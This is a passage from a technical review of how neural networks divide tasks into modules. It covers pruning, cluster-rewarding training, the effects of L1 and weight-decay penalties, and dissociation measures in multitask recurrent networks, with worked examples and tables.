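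The division became visible when Patil and colleagues removed as much of the network as they could without losing accuracy. Their procedure has two stages:

1. **Neurons:** Estimate how much the error would change if each hidden neuron were silent, remove the neurons with the lowest scores and retrain. Repeat until accuracy falls, return to the last good network and try again with half the step size, until removing even one more neuron fails.
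2. **Connections:** Do the same with connections, removing those with the smallest weights.

Pruning connections was enough to pass the path test on the four-input task. A different task showed why it helps to prune neurons first. That task computes three intermediate values from four inputs, then two values from those three, and each of the two determines eight outputs. Hidden layers of three and two neurons are enough to learn it, but in unpruned networks almost every hidden neuron carried a substantial part of the path strength, however wide the layers were.

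Pruning only the connections usually reduced the second hidden layer to two important neurons, but it didn't isolate the three important neurons in the first layer. Patil and colleagues suspect that removing some connections from every neuron early on left no neuron with enough inputs to compute the three values. Pruning neurons before connections solved this problem.

To find groups in the pruned network, they listed the later neurons that each neuron can reach and used a variant of Q to group neurons with similar lists. They then merged groups in neighbouring layers if most of their connections ran between them. This grouping is output-side because it depends on where a neuron's activity can go.

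Q works poorly when all the neurons in a layer belong in one group or when each belongs in its own. Patil and colleagues added a test for these cases. For example, if one neuron reaches 6 of the 10 later neurons and another reaches 5, they would share 6 × 5/10 = 3 on average by chance, so sharing fewer than 3 is a reason to separate them.

The method also worked on a larger problem, in which a network receives an image of two handwritten digits side by side and has separate outputs for each. In 33 of 36 runs, the pruned network split into two completely separate modules, one per digit.

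### When pruning does not recover the division

Recovery became less reliable as the inputs of two subtasks overlapped more. Patil and colleagues tested pairs of subtasks that shared none, some or all of their inputs. When each subtask had only one input of its own and three shared inputs, the method often put all the early hidden neurons into one group, even when it separated the outputs correctly. Pruning may contribute to this, because keeping as few neurons as possible favours hidden neurons that compute something useful to both subtasks.

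A network also needs enough layers to separate its subtasks. For a task with five levels, counting the inputs and outputs, shallower networks had separate modules for the two subtasks that use separate inputs, but a single module for the later ones. Recovery was also worse when fewer outputs used a subtask's result, since sharing a neuron then saves fewer connections.

Many of the runs counted as failures found a valid decomposition of the Boolean function that needed only a few more connections than the intended one. The same function can have several decompositions, so even a task designed by hand does not always have a unique "true" division.

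Pruning and retraining also change the network. The two-digit result is good evidence that the task can be divided and that a compact network will divide it, but the dense network may have mixed the digits before pruning. Measuring how far an existing network has separated its tasks requires a method that leaves the network unchanged.

### Training for separate clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tried both to find clusters in existing networks and to create them during training. They divide the neurons on both sides of a layer of weights into k clusters and measure the share of squared weight that stays inside a cluster:

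$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same cluster}} w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^2}$$

If the k clusters are equal in size and unrelated to the weights, C is about 1/k. Golechha and colleagues tried two ways of finding better clusters. One grouped neurons that had strong weights between them. The other used gradients, the corrections that weights receive during training, assuming that weights that change together belong to the same mechanism.

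Neither found well-separated clusters. Gradients worked slightly better, but in a network trained on the photographs in ten classes, C was only 0.6 for two clusters, compared with 0.5 by chance. The results for Pythia-70m, a small language model, were similar, and with four or more clusters C was close to chance or slightly below it.

They then added a term to the training objective that rewards a high C. They used equal blocks of neighbouring neurons as the clusters, because starting from the gradient-based clusters gave no lasting advantage. The table shows C for Pythia-70m before this training and after two passes through the data.

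| Clusters | By chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The wiring was now almost completely separate, but the clusters did not specialize more than arbitrary blocks of neurons in ordinary networks. In the photograph classifier, one cluster could recognize trucks on its own, and silencing it ruined their recognition, but blocks in the network trained without the reward also specialized in particular classes. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, an earlier workshop version by Golechha et al. (2024), had reported that the clusters learn different and disjoint circuits. The comparison with ordinary networks makes it hard to attribute this to the training method.

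In Gemma, a larger language model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the clusters did not specialize by type of question with or without the reward, and the clustered model performed worse. The evidence from GPT-2 is unclear because the 2025 paper gives opposite readings of the same chart. According to the main text, one or two clusters could each answer most examples alone in the clustered model, compared with three or four in the ordinary one. The appendix instead reports that more clusters could answer alone in the clustered model.

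Training for separate clusters changed the size of circuits, the parts of a network that remain after a program removes every connection that isn't needed to recognize a given class. In the photograph classifier, circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61 percent more weights than those in the clustered one. Golechha and colleagues calculate that connections between clusters make up less than 0.4 percent of the network's 271,424 weights, so removing them can't directly account for the difference. They conclude that the training reorganized the circuits. Smaller circuits are easier to study, but their size alone doesn't show how many weights two classes share.

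## A five-task network under sparsity: layers and training stages compared

Shi and colleagues penalised the size of the weights in their five-task arithmetic network. This encourages the network to use fewer connections but doesn't favour any particular way of grouping them, whereas Golechha and colleagues rewarded their network for forming separate clusters. Shi and colleagues then compared how many weights served one rule and how many served several, in each layer and at five stages of training.

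### The network and the penalty

The network receives a and b as seven-bit numbers through 14 inputs. Each of the five rules (a+b, ab, a², b² and a(a+b)) has seven outputs, one for each of the last seven binary digits of its result. The network has three fully connected hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons each, and its 194,700 weights form four blocks: 4,200 into the first hidden layer, 90,000 into the second, 90,000 into the third and 10,500 into the outputs.

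Training reduces

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{r} L_r \; + \; \lambda \sum_{B} \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{q \in B} |w_q|^{\gamma}$$

where L_r is the squared error on rule r, B runs over the four blocks and |B| is the number of weights in a block. The exponent γ sets the form of the penalty. The default, γ = 1, is the L1 penalty, and γ = 2 is the squared penalty, also known as weight decay. In their main comparisons, Shi and colleagues label networks by a strength of 5λ, so "strength 5" means λ = 1.

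The penalty averages over each block, so it acts more strongly on each weight in a smaller block. Under L1, it pushes a weight in the first block towards zero about 21 times as strongly as a weight in the second or third.

### Scoring and sorting the weights

To score a weight q, the program sets it to zero, runs the network on test examples and measures how much the outputs of each rule change:

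$$S_{r,q} = \operatorname{mean}_x \left\| f_r(x) - f_r^{(-q)}(x) \right\|^2$$

Here f_r(x) denotes the seven outputs of rule r, and the superscript marks the network without the weight. In a benchmark on three networks, scoring all 194,700 weights this way took about 13 seconds per network. The score measures change in output, not loss of accuracy, so a weight can have a nonzero score even if removing it never changes a rounded answer.

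Shi and colleagues also used a first-order estimate that takes less computation, which multiplies the squared weight by the mean squared slope of the outputs with respect to that weight. The estimate is good when the outputs change in proportion to the weight, but less reliable when removing the weight would switch a ReLU neuron on or off. They compared finished networks mainly by ablation and used the estimate for the training curves.

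Each rule then selects the top quarter of the weights in each block, as long as their scores exceed one billionth. Each selected weight falls into one of 31 groups, according to which rules selected it. Across 30 training runs, the first block had more weights that served several rules, while the deeper blocks had more that served one rule or a small set.

The layer-by-layer counts leave out the output block because each output weight leads to a single rule's output and so can only be exclusive.

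### What a fixed quarter does to the count

The procedure selects the same share of a block's weights for every rule, however many the rule needs. If addition needed 1,000 of the 90,000 weights in a block and multiplication needed 20,000, the procedure would still select 22,500 for each. Addition would hardly use most of the weights selected for it, so their overlap with multiplication's would be weak evidence about the two computations. The share is also the same in every block, so the size of a selection can't show which layer matters most to a rule.

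Because each rule uses a quarter of the block, the five rules must share some weights, and the degree of separation can't exceed 0.94. If each rule's quarter were chosen at random, about 40 percent of the weights would serve exactly one rule, 37 percent several and 24 percent none, for a degree of separation of 0.52.

With a strong penalty, the floor limits the selection instead of the quarter, because most weights are so close to zero that removing them has no measurable effect, and fewer than a quarter pass the floor. In the networks that Shi and colleagues used for recombining parts, the smallest selection for a(a+b) was about 1.1 percent of all weights, or some 2,200. Comparing weak and strong penalties therefore also means comparing a lenient selection with a strict one, and a stricter selection can by itself raise the degree of separation.

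Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed quantile doesn't by itself show how many weights a task uses. They partly address this by using a graded score and by testing what the selected weights can do on their own.

### The score M

The graded score, which they call importance-weighted modularity, starts from the selected weights. Let V_{r,q} be the score of weight q for rule r, divided by the mean squared size of that rule's outputs. If the rule did not select the weight, V_{r,q} is 0. Then

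$$a_q = \sum_r V_{r,q}, \qquad z_q = \frac{\sum_r (V_{r,q}/a_q)^2 - \tfrac15}{1 - \tfrac15}, \qquad M = \frac{\sum_q a_q z_q}{\sum_q a_q}$$

The total a_q is the importance of the weight, and z_q measures how far that importance is concentrated on one rule. The formula for z_q is algebraically the same as Hüsken and colleagues' purity, but its shares come from ablation instead of the sizes of weights, and M counts important weights more heavily in the average.

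The following table shows three weights.

| Weight | V for the five rules | Importance a | Concentration z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 0 |

M is (8 + 0.75 + 0)/20, or 0.44, while a plain count gives a degree of separation of 1/3. If the third weight's values were 0.2 instead of 2, M would rise to 0.80 and the count would stay the same. M is therefore much less sensitive than the count to weights that a rule selected only to fill its quarter.

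Two features of the formula push M upwards. First, its shares come from squared changes, so a weight that changes one rule's outputs by 2 and another's by 1 has shares of 80 and 20 percent and a z of 0.6. With unsquared changes, z would be 0.44. Second, the formula leaves out scores below a rule's cut-off, even those that fall just short. If a weight has normalised scores of 1.0 for one rule and 0.9 for another, and the second rule's cut-off is just above 0.9, its z is 1. It would be 0.38 if both scores counted.

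### Deeper layers, later in training

Shi and colleagues repeated the selection and calculated M after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Without a penalty, M rose modestly, and the final medians for the three hidden blocks were 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277. For comparison, weight 2 in the table matters equally to two rules and has a z of 0.375.

At strength 1, the second and third blocks reached 0.440 and 0.481. At strength 5, the median in the third block rose from 0.516 after 1,000 epochs to 0.883 after 5,000. A weight that serves two rules would need about 95 percent of its importance on one of them to score 0.883. The second block levelled off at intermediate values, and the first stayed weakly specialized. At strength 10, the third block reached 0.731 after 1,000 epochs and ended at 0.874, so doubling the penalty brought separation earlier but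 did not raise its final level.

The changing size of the selections also affects M. If all selected weights were equally important, M would be 0.51 if every rule selected a random quarter of a block, and 0.88 if every rule selected a random 5 percent. A shuffled or untrained baseline is therefore needed to tell how much organisation the high value at strength 5 reflects. The comparison between strengths 0 and 1 is cleaner because the selections were about the same size. M in the third block still rose from 0.277 to 0.481, so the penalty concentrated influence on single rules. The values without a penalty are also well below 0.51, which means that the rules selected many of the same weights.

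Without the penalty, the third block was no more separated than the first, so averaging along paths can't fully explain why separation rises with depth. The penalty was strongest on the first block's weights, so a weaker penalty there can't explain that block's low score either.

The third block's position next to the outputs probably matters a great deal. If each output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, removing the weight from neuron i to last-layer neuron j changes only the activity of neuron j, and the score factorises:

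$$S_{r,\,i \to j} = \operatorname{mean}_x (\Delta h_j)^2 \; \sum_{k \,\in\, r} v_{jk}^2$$

Here Δh_j is the change in the neuron's activity and v_jk is its weight to output k. Only v_jk depends on the rule, so all 300 weights into neuron j divide their influence among the rules in the same proportions. If the penalty removes a neuron's connections to every rule but one, all of its incoming weights become exclusive to that rule at the same time. Counting the 90,000 weights in this block therefore largely amounts to counting 300 neurons by their output connections, much like the count in the what-and-where network.

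A weight in the first block can't become exclusive to one task as directly, because its effects spread through two more hidden layers. Separating tasks this early in the network is also less useful. Four of the five rules use a and four use b, so features of either number can help several rules.

Shi and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that early features are too entangled for an L1 penalty to find exactly the connections each task needs, and that later layers make the features easier to tell apart. They prove that the penalty can find these connections in a simplified linear model if the needed features are strong enough and not too correlated with the unneeded ones. Applying this result to the real network requires assuming that the network behaves like the linear model near its trained weights.

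### The form of the penalty

At strength 5, exponents of 0.5 and 1 both gave small selections and strong separation in the deeper blocks. The squared penalty gave much larger selections and a lower M there.

This is because an L1 penalty pushes on a weight with constant force, so it can drive an unimportant weight all the way to zero. The push from a squared penalty shrinks with the weight and is almost gone when the weight is small, so many weak connections between tasks can survive it.

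The three forms of penalty are not equally severe at the same strength setting. The squared penalty pushes a weight of 0.05 toward zero only a tenth as hard as the L1 penalty does. Some of the difference between the forms may therefore come from their effective strength. Comparing networks with equal accuracy or equally large selections would help to separate this effect from that of the form itself.

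### Keeping only one rule's weights

Scoring weights one at a time can miss redundant connections, and it can't show whether the selected weights work together. Shi and colleagues therefore kept the weights selected for one rule, set all other weights in all four blocks to zero, left the biases unchanged, and tested the remaining network on every rule. They report relative accuracy, the remaining network's accuracy divided by the full network's.

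The selected weights preserved much of the accuracy on their own rule and less on the others. Without a penalty, each rule's selection kept about a quarter of the network but still lost some accuracy on that rule. At penalty strength 1, selections of similar size preserved substantially more. At strength 5, far smaller selections came close to the full network's accuracy. M measures how concentrated the influence of the selected weights is, so it can't be used to determine whether those weights are enough to perform the task.

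The drop on the other rules is harder to interpret because accuracy counts individual bits. Over all possible inputs, a network that always gave the most common value of each bit would get 50 percent of the bits right for a+b, 57 percent for ab and a(a+b), and 69 percent for the two squares. The second-lowest bit of a square, for example, is always 0. If the full network gets 78 percent of the bits right on a(a+b), the lowest accuracy in the recombination runs, this fixed answer has a relative accuracy of 0.73. A network can therefore have a relative accuracy of about 0.7 on a rule it no longer computes at all.

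The test also omits the inverted masks that Csordás and colleagues used, so it shows that the selected weights are sufficient but not that they are necessary.

The pattern held for two other sets of rules, one using logical operations such as AND and XOR and the other using arithmetic on pairs of handwritten digits. It also appeared in a small transformer with two attention blocks and a width of 32, trained 23 times on the arithmetic rules. The selected weights again preserved their own rule better than the others, by an amount that varied between rules. The evidence that separation increases with depth comes only from the fully connected network.

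In another experiment, Shi and colleagues emphasised one rule during training by multiplying its error by five. Emphasising ab or a(a+b) improved the average accuracy on all five rules. Emphasising either square improved accuracy on that square but lowered it on other rules, and emphasising a+b lowered accuracy on every rule. Here they measured separation as the difference between a selection's relative accuracy on its own rule and its average on the other four. This difference was largest, at 0.16 to 0.19, when ab or a(a+b) was emphasised. It was much smaller when a square was emphasised, even though that square had improved while other rules got worse.

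### Recombining the parts

The fifth rule can be built from the others, since a(a+b) = a² + ab. Shi and colleagues used this to test whether the selected weights for a rule, which they call a functional token, still work outside their original setting. They tried two arrangements, both without retraining:

1. The addition part computes a+b. Its rounded output and a then go to the multiplication part.
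2. The square and multiplication parts compute a² and ab. Their rounded outputs then go to the addition part.

Keeping only the last seven bits at each step does not itself cause errors, because the last seven bits of a sum or product depend only on the last seven bits of its inputs. Both arrangements recovered much of the accuracy on a(a+b). At strengths 5 and 10 they matched or exceeded the full network, which made some errors on that rule.

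This is good evidence that each part performs a usable operation, but not that the parts are separate, because each runs as its own copy of the network. The addition and multiplication parts could share all their weights and recombination would still work. It also worked without a penalty, using much larger parts.

### Why weight decay can favour shared neurons

The weaker separation under the squared penalty fits a theorem in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023). The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of neurons, such as ReLU neurons, whose output doubles when their input doubles.

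Let w be the list of a neuron's incoming weights and v the list of its outgoing weights, with lengths ‖w‖ and ‖v‖. Rescaling a ReLU neuron leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the penalty ‖w‖² + ‖v‖². The penalty is smallest when the two lengths are equal, and it is then 2‖w‖‖v‖. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023) derives the same result. If we rescale every neuron so that ‖w‖ = 1, weight decay therefore amounts to a penalty proportional to

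$$\sum_k \|v_k\| = \sum_k \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j v_{kj}^2}$$

where k runs over the neurons and j over the outputs.

Suppose that two neurons have the same incoming weights. One has an outgoing weight of 3 to task 1, and the other has an outgoing weight of 4 to task 2. The penalty for the two neurons is 3 + 4 = 7. A single neuron with both outgoing weights computes the same outputs, but its penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5.

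The theorem extends this to neurons that are only similar. If the incoming weights of two neurons are close enough and the neurons serve entirely different outputs, then deleting one and giving its outgoing weights to the other strictly lowers the total of error and penalty. The proof compares two quantities. The saving in the penalty is proportional to

$$\|v_1\| + \|v_2\| - \|v_1 + v_2\|$$

which is positive because v₁ and v₂ have no output in common. The swap also changes the network's answers slightly, which may increase the error. But for an ordinary continuous error function, this increase shrinks towards zero as the incoming weights become more alike, while the saving stays the same. Below some distance, the saving is larger. That distance depends on the data and on the strength of the penalty.

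Shenouda and colleagues illustrate the effect with a network of 150 hidden neurons and three outputs, trained on 50 examples. With weight decay, five neurons remained active, and all three outputs used them. With an L1 penalty, 85 remained active, with little sharing between outputs. With no penalty, 130 remained active. The correct answers came from a random network with five hidden neurons, so sharing five neurons was a natural solution. The L1 coefficient was also a thousand times smaller than the weight decay coefficient, because Shenouda and colleagues chose the largest value of each that still let the network fit the data.

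Even unrelated tasks can share neurons. Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024), in *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, studied networks with a single input number that fit several sets of labels exactly with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. The best solution almost always joins each task's neighbouring data points with straight lines. The fitted functions for all the tasks then change slope at the same points, and the neurons that produce these changes serve every output. Exceptions require a precise coincidence in the data. With only one input, neurons that bend at the same point are nearly interchangeable, so there are constant opportunities to merge them, but with many inputs, two tasks may need quite different incoming weights.

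### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't prove Shi and colleagues' result. Their network has three hidden layers, their penalty averages over blocks, and M counts weights instead of neurons. The theorem also doesn't cover two neurons with clearly different incoming weights, and it doesn't guarantee that training will find the network with the lower penalty.

Merging duplicates cannot be the whole difference between the two penalties either, because it also lowers an L1 penalty on both incoming and outgoing weights. After the best rescaling, a neuron's L1 penalty is twice the square root of the product of its summed absolute incoming weights and its summed absolute outgoing weights. If the absolute incoming weights in the example sum to 1, the penalty is 2√3 + 2√4 ≈ 7.5 for the two separate neurons and 2√7 ≈ 5.3 for the merged one.

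The penalties differ more in how they treat a small extra connection. Suppose a neuron has an outgoing weight of 3 to task 1 and could slightly improve task 2 with an outgoing weight of 0.1. Adding this connection raises the neuron's penalty by 0.06 percent under weight decay and by 1.7 percent under L1, about 30 times as much. Weight decay thus lets neurons keep weak connections to other tasks with almost no added penalty, and this kind of sharing lowers M.

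### Penalties on activity

A squared penalty can favour separation if it applies to the neurons' activity as well as the weights. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) trained a version of the what-and-where network with 25 ReLU neurons and squared penalties on both. Its hidden neurons split into two groups, one for "what" and one for "where". Without these constraints, the neurons responded to both tasks.

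They explain this with a linear model in which activity can't be negative. A neuron that encodes a variable running from −1 to 1 needs a constant offset of 1 to stay at or above zero. Encoding two such variables in separate neurons takes an offset of 1 in each, which adds 1² + 1² = 2 to the squared activity. A single neuron that encodes their sum needs an offset of 2, which adds 4, so separate neurons use less activity. But if the two variables are never low together, so that their sum never falls below −1, the mixed neuron needs an offset of only 1. That adds 1 to the squared activity, which is less than separate neurons add.

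In this model, only the activity penalty drives separation. Whether separation occurs depends more on which extreme combinations of the variables appear in the data than on how strongly the variables are correlated. Dorrell and colleagues tested this in the what-and-where network by leaving out combinations of shape and position. Removing several from one corner of the range produced mixed neurons, while removing combinations along the diagonals did not.

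This agrees with the finding by Qian and colleagues that a squared penalty separated the wiring only when it took activity into account. It doesn't contradict the theorem about neuron sharing, because that theorem applies to neurons that respond to nearly the same thing, and "what" and "where" require different responses.

### Penalising length and fixing the number of weights

*Seeing is Believing* (2023) places neurons in a geometric space, penalises long connections and swaps neurons when this shortens the wiring. *Growing Brains* (2023) applies this method to a recurrent network that performs 20 cognitive tasks, and reports modules that are distinct in both wiring and function.

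Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code with a fixed number of non-zero weights, keeping only the largest weights in each block after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. For each of 20 small tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they used learned masks to find the smallest circuit that performed the task well. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit's parts severely harmed performance on its task, so the parts were necessary as well as sufficient. Sparser models of a given size were less capable, however, with higher loss.

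Small circuits leave less room for overlap, but circuit size does not measure separation, because two small circuits can consist of the same parts. The circuit for closing strings relies on four main components and uses nine of their 41 connections to the rest of the model. The other 32 may serve other tasks. Some of the circuit's neurons did respond to other things in ordinary code, so even in a very sparse model, a neuron with a clear role in one task can be shared.

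## Networks trained on cognitive tasks: when neurons look shared but the computations separate

If a network separates its tasks by using different combinations of the same neurons, a count of exclusive neurons will miss the separation. This can happen in recurrent networks trained on many short laboratory tasks. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained one such network, with 256 neurons, on 20 tasks modelled on experiments with animals. The network receives directions on a circle through two input channels, which represent two features such as motion and colour. A further set of inputs, one per task, specifies which task to perform, and the network outputs a direction.

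In the Anti task, the network has to point away from a single stimulus. In DM1 (for "decision-making"), two stimuli appear in the first channel, and the network has to point to the stronger one. The tasks use the same output neurons and largely the same inputs, and every hidden neuron can influence every other, so a measure based only on wiring would count all the hidden neurons as shared.

### Fractional task variance

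Yang and colleagues therefore measured how much each neuron's activity varies with the stimulus. They ran the network without noise on many stimuli from one task, calculated the variance of the neuron's activity across these stimuli at each moment, and averaged it over the trial. The result is the neuron's task variance, TV. For two tasks A and B, the fractional task variance is

$$\text{FTV}(A,B) = \frac{TV_A - TV_B}{TV_A + TV_B}$$

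Fractional task variance is +1 if the neuron's activity varies only in task A, −1 if it varies only in task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. A neuron with variances of 0.09 in task A and 0.01 in task B scores (0.09 − 0.01)/(0.09 + 0.01), or 0.8. For two tasks, purity is the square of this kind of score, but with each task's share calculated from weights instead of activity.

The score does not measure activity that is constant within a task. A neuron that stays at 0.8 throughout task A and at 0 throughout task B has no task variance in either, although it may switch the network between the two tasks.

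Yang and colleagues grouped neurons with similar task variances across all 20 tasks and found about 15 clusters in an example network. Silencing the clusters one at a time showed that one was specialized for the Anti family of tasks, and two others for decisions based on the first and second channels. Most clusters therefore served a process that several tasks need rather than a single task.

In one pair of tasks, stimuli appear in both channels, but each task requires the network to ignore a different one. The neurons divided clearly into three groups. Some varied mainly when the first channel mattered, some mainly when the second did, and some equally in both tasks. These groups correspond to N₁, N₂ and N₁₂ in the basic count. Silencing either of the first two groups ruined only the corresponding task, while silencing the shared group harmed all the decision tasks. For this pair, the count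 from activity therefore agrees with the double dissociation from silencing.

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) explain why damage to a cluster affects related tasks together. Their networks reused dynamical motifs, their term for patterns of activity that carry out one step, such as holding a direction in memory. Networks almost ten times larger, trained without noise, still shared motifs, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the sharing. Reuse also helped a network learn a new task, which was to remember a stimulus and then point away from it. The network had already learned the necessary motifs from two other tasks, and it learned the new one quickly even though Driscoll and colleagues trained only the weights from the new task's input.

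### The activation function

The number of clusters depended strongly on the activation function, the fixed function that a neuron applies to its summed input. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, gives an output that is always positive and has no upper limit. Tanh keeps the output between −1 and 1. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings. More than 80 percent of the networks with softplus or ReLU neurons had over five clusters. About 80 percent of those with tanh, or with a version of tanh that replaces negative values with zero, had only two, the fewest the clustering method allowed.

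Driscoll and colleagues found that tanh networks have similar clusters, but these don't line up with individual neurons. They argue that training places computations that might interfere with each other in perpendicular directions of activity. If activity can't be negative and training penalises high activity, these directions tend to line up with individual neurons. Two patterns of activity are perpendicular if multiplying their values for each neuron and adding the products gives zero. If no value is negative, the products can't cancel, so perpendicular patterns can't use the same neuron. Tanh allows negative activity, so patterns such as (1, 1) and (−1, 1) can use the same two neurons and still be perpendicular.

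This agrees with the model of Dorrell and colleagues, in which non-negative activity and an activity penalty separate variables into different neurons. But non-negativity can't fully explain the earlier result, because the version of tanh without negative values also produced few clusters. Tanh's upper limit may matter too. The comparison is also imperfect, because plain recurrent networks with either kind of tanh failed to learn all 20 tasks, and the tanh networks that succeeded used a more complex gated design.

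### Two shared neurons, two exclusive directions

Suppose a network stores a signal a during task A and a signal b during task B, using two neurons:

$$h_1 = \frac{a - b}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{a + b}{\sqrt 2}$$

In task A, b is 0, and in task B, a is 0. If the signals have the same variance, each neuron varies equally in both tasks. Both have a fractional task variance of 0, so both are shared and the degree of separation is 0. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees and measure activity along the new ones:

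$$u = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt 2} = a, \qquad v = \frac{h_2 - h_1}{\sqrt 2} = b$$

The two new directions score +1 and −1, and the degree of separation is 1. Nothing in the network has changed.

Ablation gives the same contrast. Setting h₁ to zero halves the signal along u in task A and along v in task B, so it harms both tasks equally. Setting the signal along u to zero removes a completely and leaves b intact.

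Rotation alone can't separate some pairs of signals. If h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b, task A moves the activity along the first axis and task B moves it along the diagonal, 45 degrees away. A rotation preserves this angle, so it can't make the two directions perpendicular. The linear map z₁ = h₁ − h₂ and z₂ = h₂ separates them by stretching some directions about 2.6 times as much as others.

Yang and colleagues used random rotations as a baseline. After a random rotation, each axis mixes many neurons, so the axes tend to have similar fractional task variances. The actual neurons in their softplus networks had a clearly different distribution of fractional task variances, so the neurons' axes were not like random ones. A network whose neurons do look like random axes may still have a rotation that separates its tasks, but finding it requires a search.

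### Searching for separate directions

Saha and colleagues carried out this search in recurrent networks of 256 neurons, trained on 11 of these tasks with either softplus or tanh neurons. Both kinds exceeded 95 percent accuracy on every task. A matrix Q converts the network's activity h into new coordinates, which fall into three blocks:

$$z = Qh = [\, z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{rest}} \,]$$

They compare three levels of freedom for Q:

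1. At the neuron level, Q can only reorder the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
2. At the orthogonal level, Q can rotate the axes.
3. At the linear level, Q can be any invertible matrix whose condition number, the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest, stays within a limit.

Each level includes the previous one and adds many adjustable parameters. A rotation in 256 dimensions has 32,640 angles, and a general 256 × 256 matrix has 65,536 entries.

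To find Q, a program freezes the network and trains Q together with two simple readouts. One readout must produce the correct output for task A from z_A alone, and the other must do the same for task B from z_B. The search starts from the neurons with the most extreme fractional task variances, and the linear search starts from the best rotation. Every 100 rounds, the program estimates how well the blocks dissociate the tasks, and at the end it keeps the version with the best estimate. The training objective rewards only blocks that are sufficient for their tasks, but choosing the final version this way also selects for dissociation.

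The test uses the full network on 500 new trials per task. At every time step, the experimenters convert the activity to z, set one block to zero, convert the result back to activity and let the network continue.

### Scoring a double dissociation

Let the selective loss for each task be the drop in accuracy when its own block is missing, and the collateral loss the drop when the other task's block is missing. The double dissociation index is

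$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(\min(\text{selective losses}) - \max(\text{collateral losses}),\; 0\big)$$

The index uses the weaker of the two intended effects and the worse of the two side effects, so one strong result can't make up for a weak one. Saha and colleagues also trained ten tanh networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a context signal. The table gives the networks' average accuracy at the linear level.

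| Directions set to zero | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion block | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour block | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| The rest | 0.724 | 0.720 |

The selective losses are 0.364 and 0.314, and the collateral losses are 0.026 and 0.036. The index calculated from these averages is 0.314 − 0.036, or 0.278. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. If ablation can't push accuracy below that, the highest possible index is 0.372.

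The index leaves out the last row, which shows that both judgements also depend on directions outside the two blocks. A high index therefore means that each task has some directions of its own, but the tasks can still share a lot. To measure how far the tasks are separated across directions, an experimenter would also have to measure how much each task depends on those outside the two blocks.

The index also does not distinguish between kinds of failure. It is 0 both when neither ablation has any effect and when both have large selective effects with equally large side effects.

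### Anti and DM1

Anti and DM1 are a natural test because Yang and colleagues had found that the two tasks share almost no neurons in softplus networks. The table shows Saha and colleagues' results for this pair.

| | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the fractional task variance | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Specialized neurons | 74% | 30% |
| DDI, neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| DDI, rotated directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
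| DDI, general linear directions | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A neuron counts as specialized here if its fractional task variance is above 0.5 or below −0.5. This rule is lenient, because a neuron qualifies once its variance is three times as large in one task as in the other, a purity of only 0.25. Even so, only 30 percent of the tanh neurons are specialized, and silencing the most specialized ones produces no double dissociation. Searching for a better set of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. The two tasks still separate fairly well along rotated directions, and better along general linear ones.

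An answer counts as correct if it lies within 36 degrees of the target, so a network pointing at random would be right 20 percent of the time. If ablation reduces the network to random pointing, the index can't exceed about 0.8. The softplus scores for directions are close to that limit.

In the softplus networks, the linear score is slightly lower than the rotated one. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the search evidently doesn't always find the best solution. The low neuron score for tanh could be an underestimate for the same reason, though the gap between 0.08 and 0.37 is large.

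Some of the collateral loss in the tanh networks may also be general damage from setting activity to zero. Replacing the activity with its average would reduce this damage.

### Could the search create the separation?

A search over tens of thousands of adjustable numbers might find directions that dissociate any two tasks. Testing on held-out trials rules out a solution that works only for the trials used in the search. It doesn't correct for reporting the best result from several block sizes and limits on stretching, as Saha and colleagues did for this pair's linear scores.

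They also chose the best setting for two other pairs of tasks: DM1 with a version that has a delay between the stimuli, and DM1 with a version in which the network must also ignore the second channel. The highest linear scores were 0.052 and 0.048 with softplus, and 0.000 and 0.002 with tanh, so choosing the best setting wasn't enough to produce a clear double dissociation.

However, the pair with the delay was unlikely to score high. The delayed task needs everything that DM1 needs, plus memory, so damaging the network's ability to compare stimuli should harm both tasks. A network could have a separate memory for the delayed task and still score 0, because a higher score requires each task to depend on something that the other doesn't need.

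Saha and colleagues ran a more direct control on the ten motion-and-colour networks. For each learned matrix, they generated 100 random matrices that stretched activity by the same amounts but in different directions. They also repeated the search five times per network after shuffling the correct answers.

| Matrix | DDI |
|---|---|
| Learned with the correct answers | 0.261 |
| Random directions, same stretching | 0.001 |
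| Learned with shuffled answers | 0.010 |

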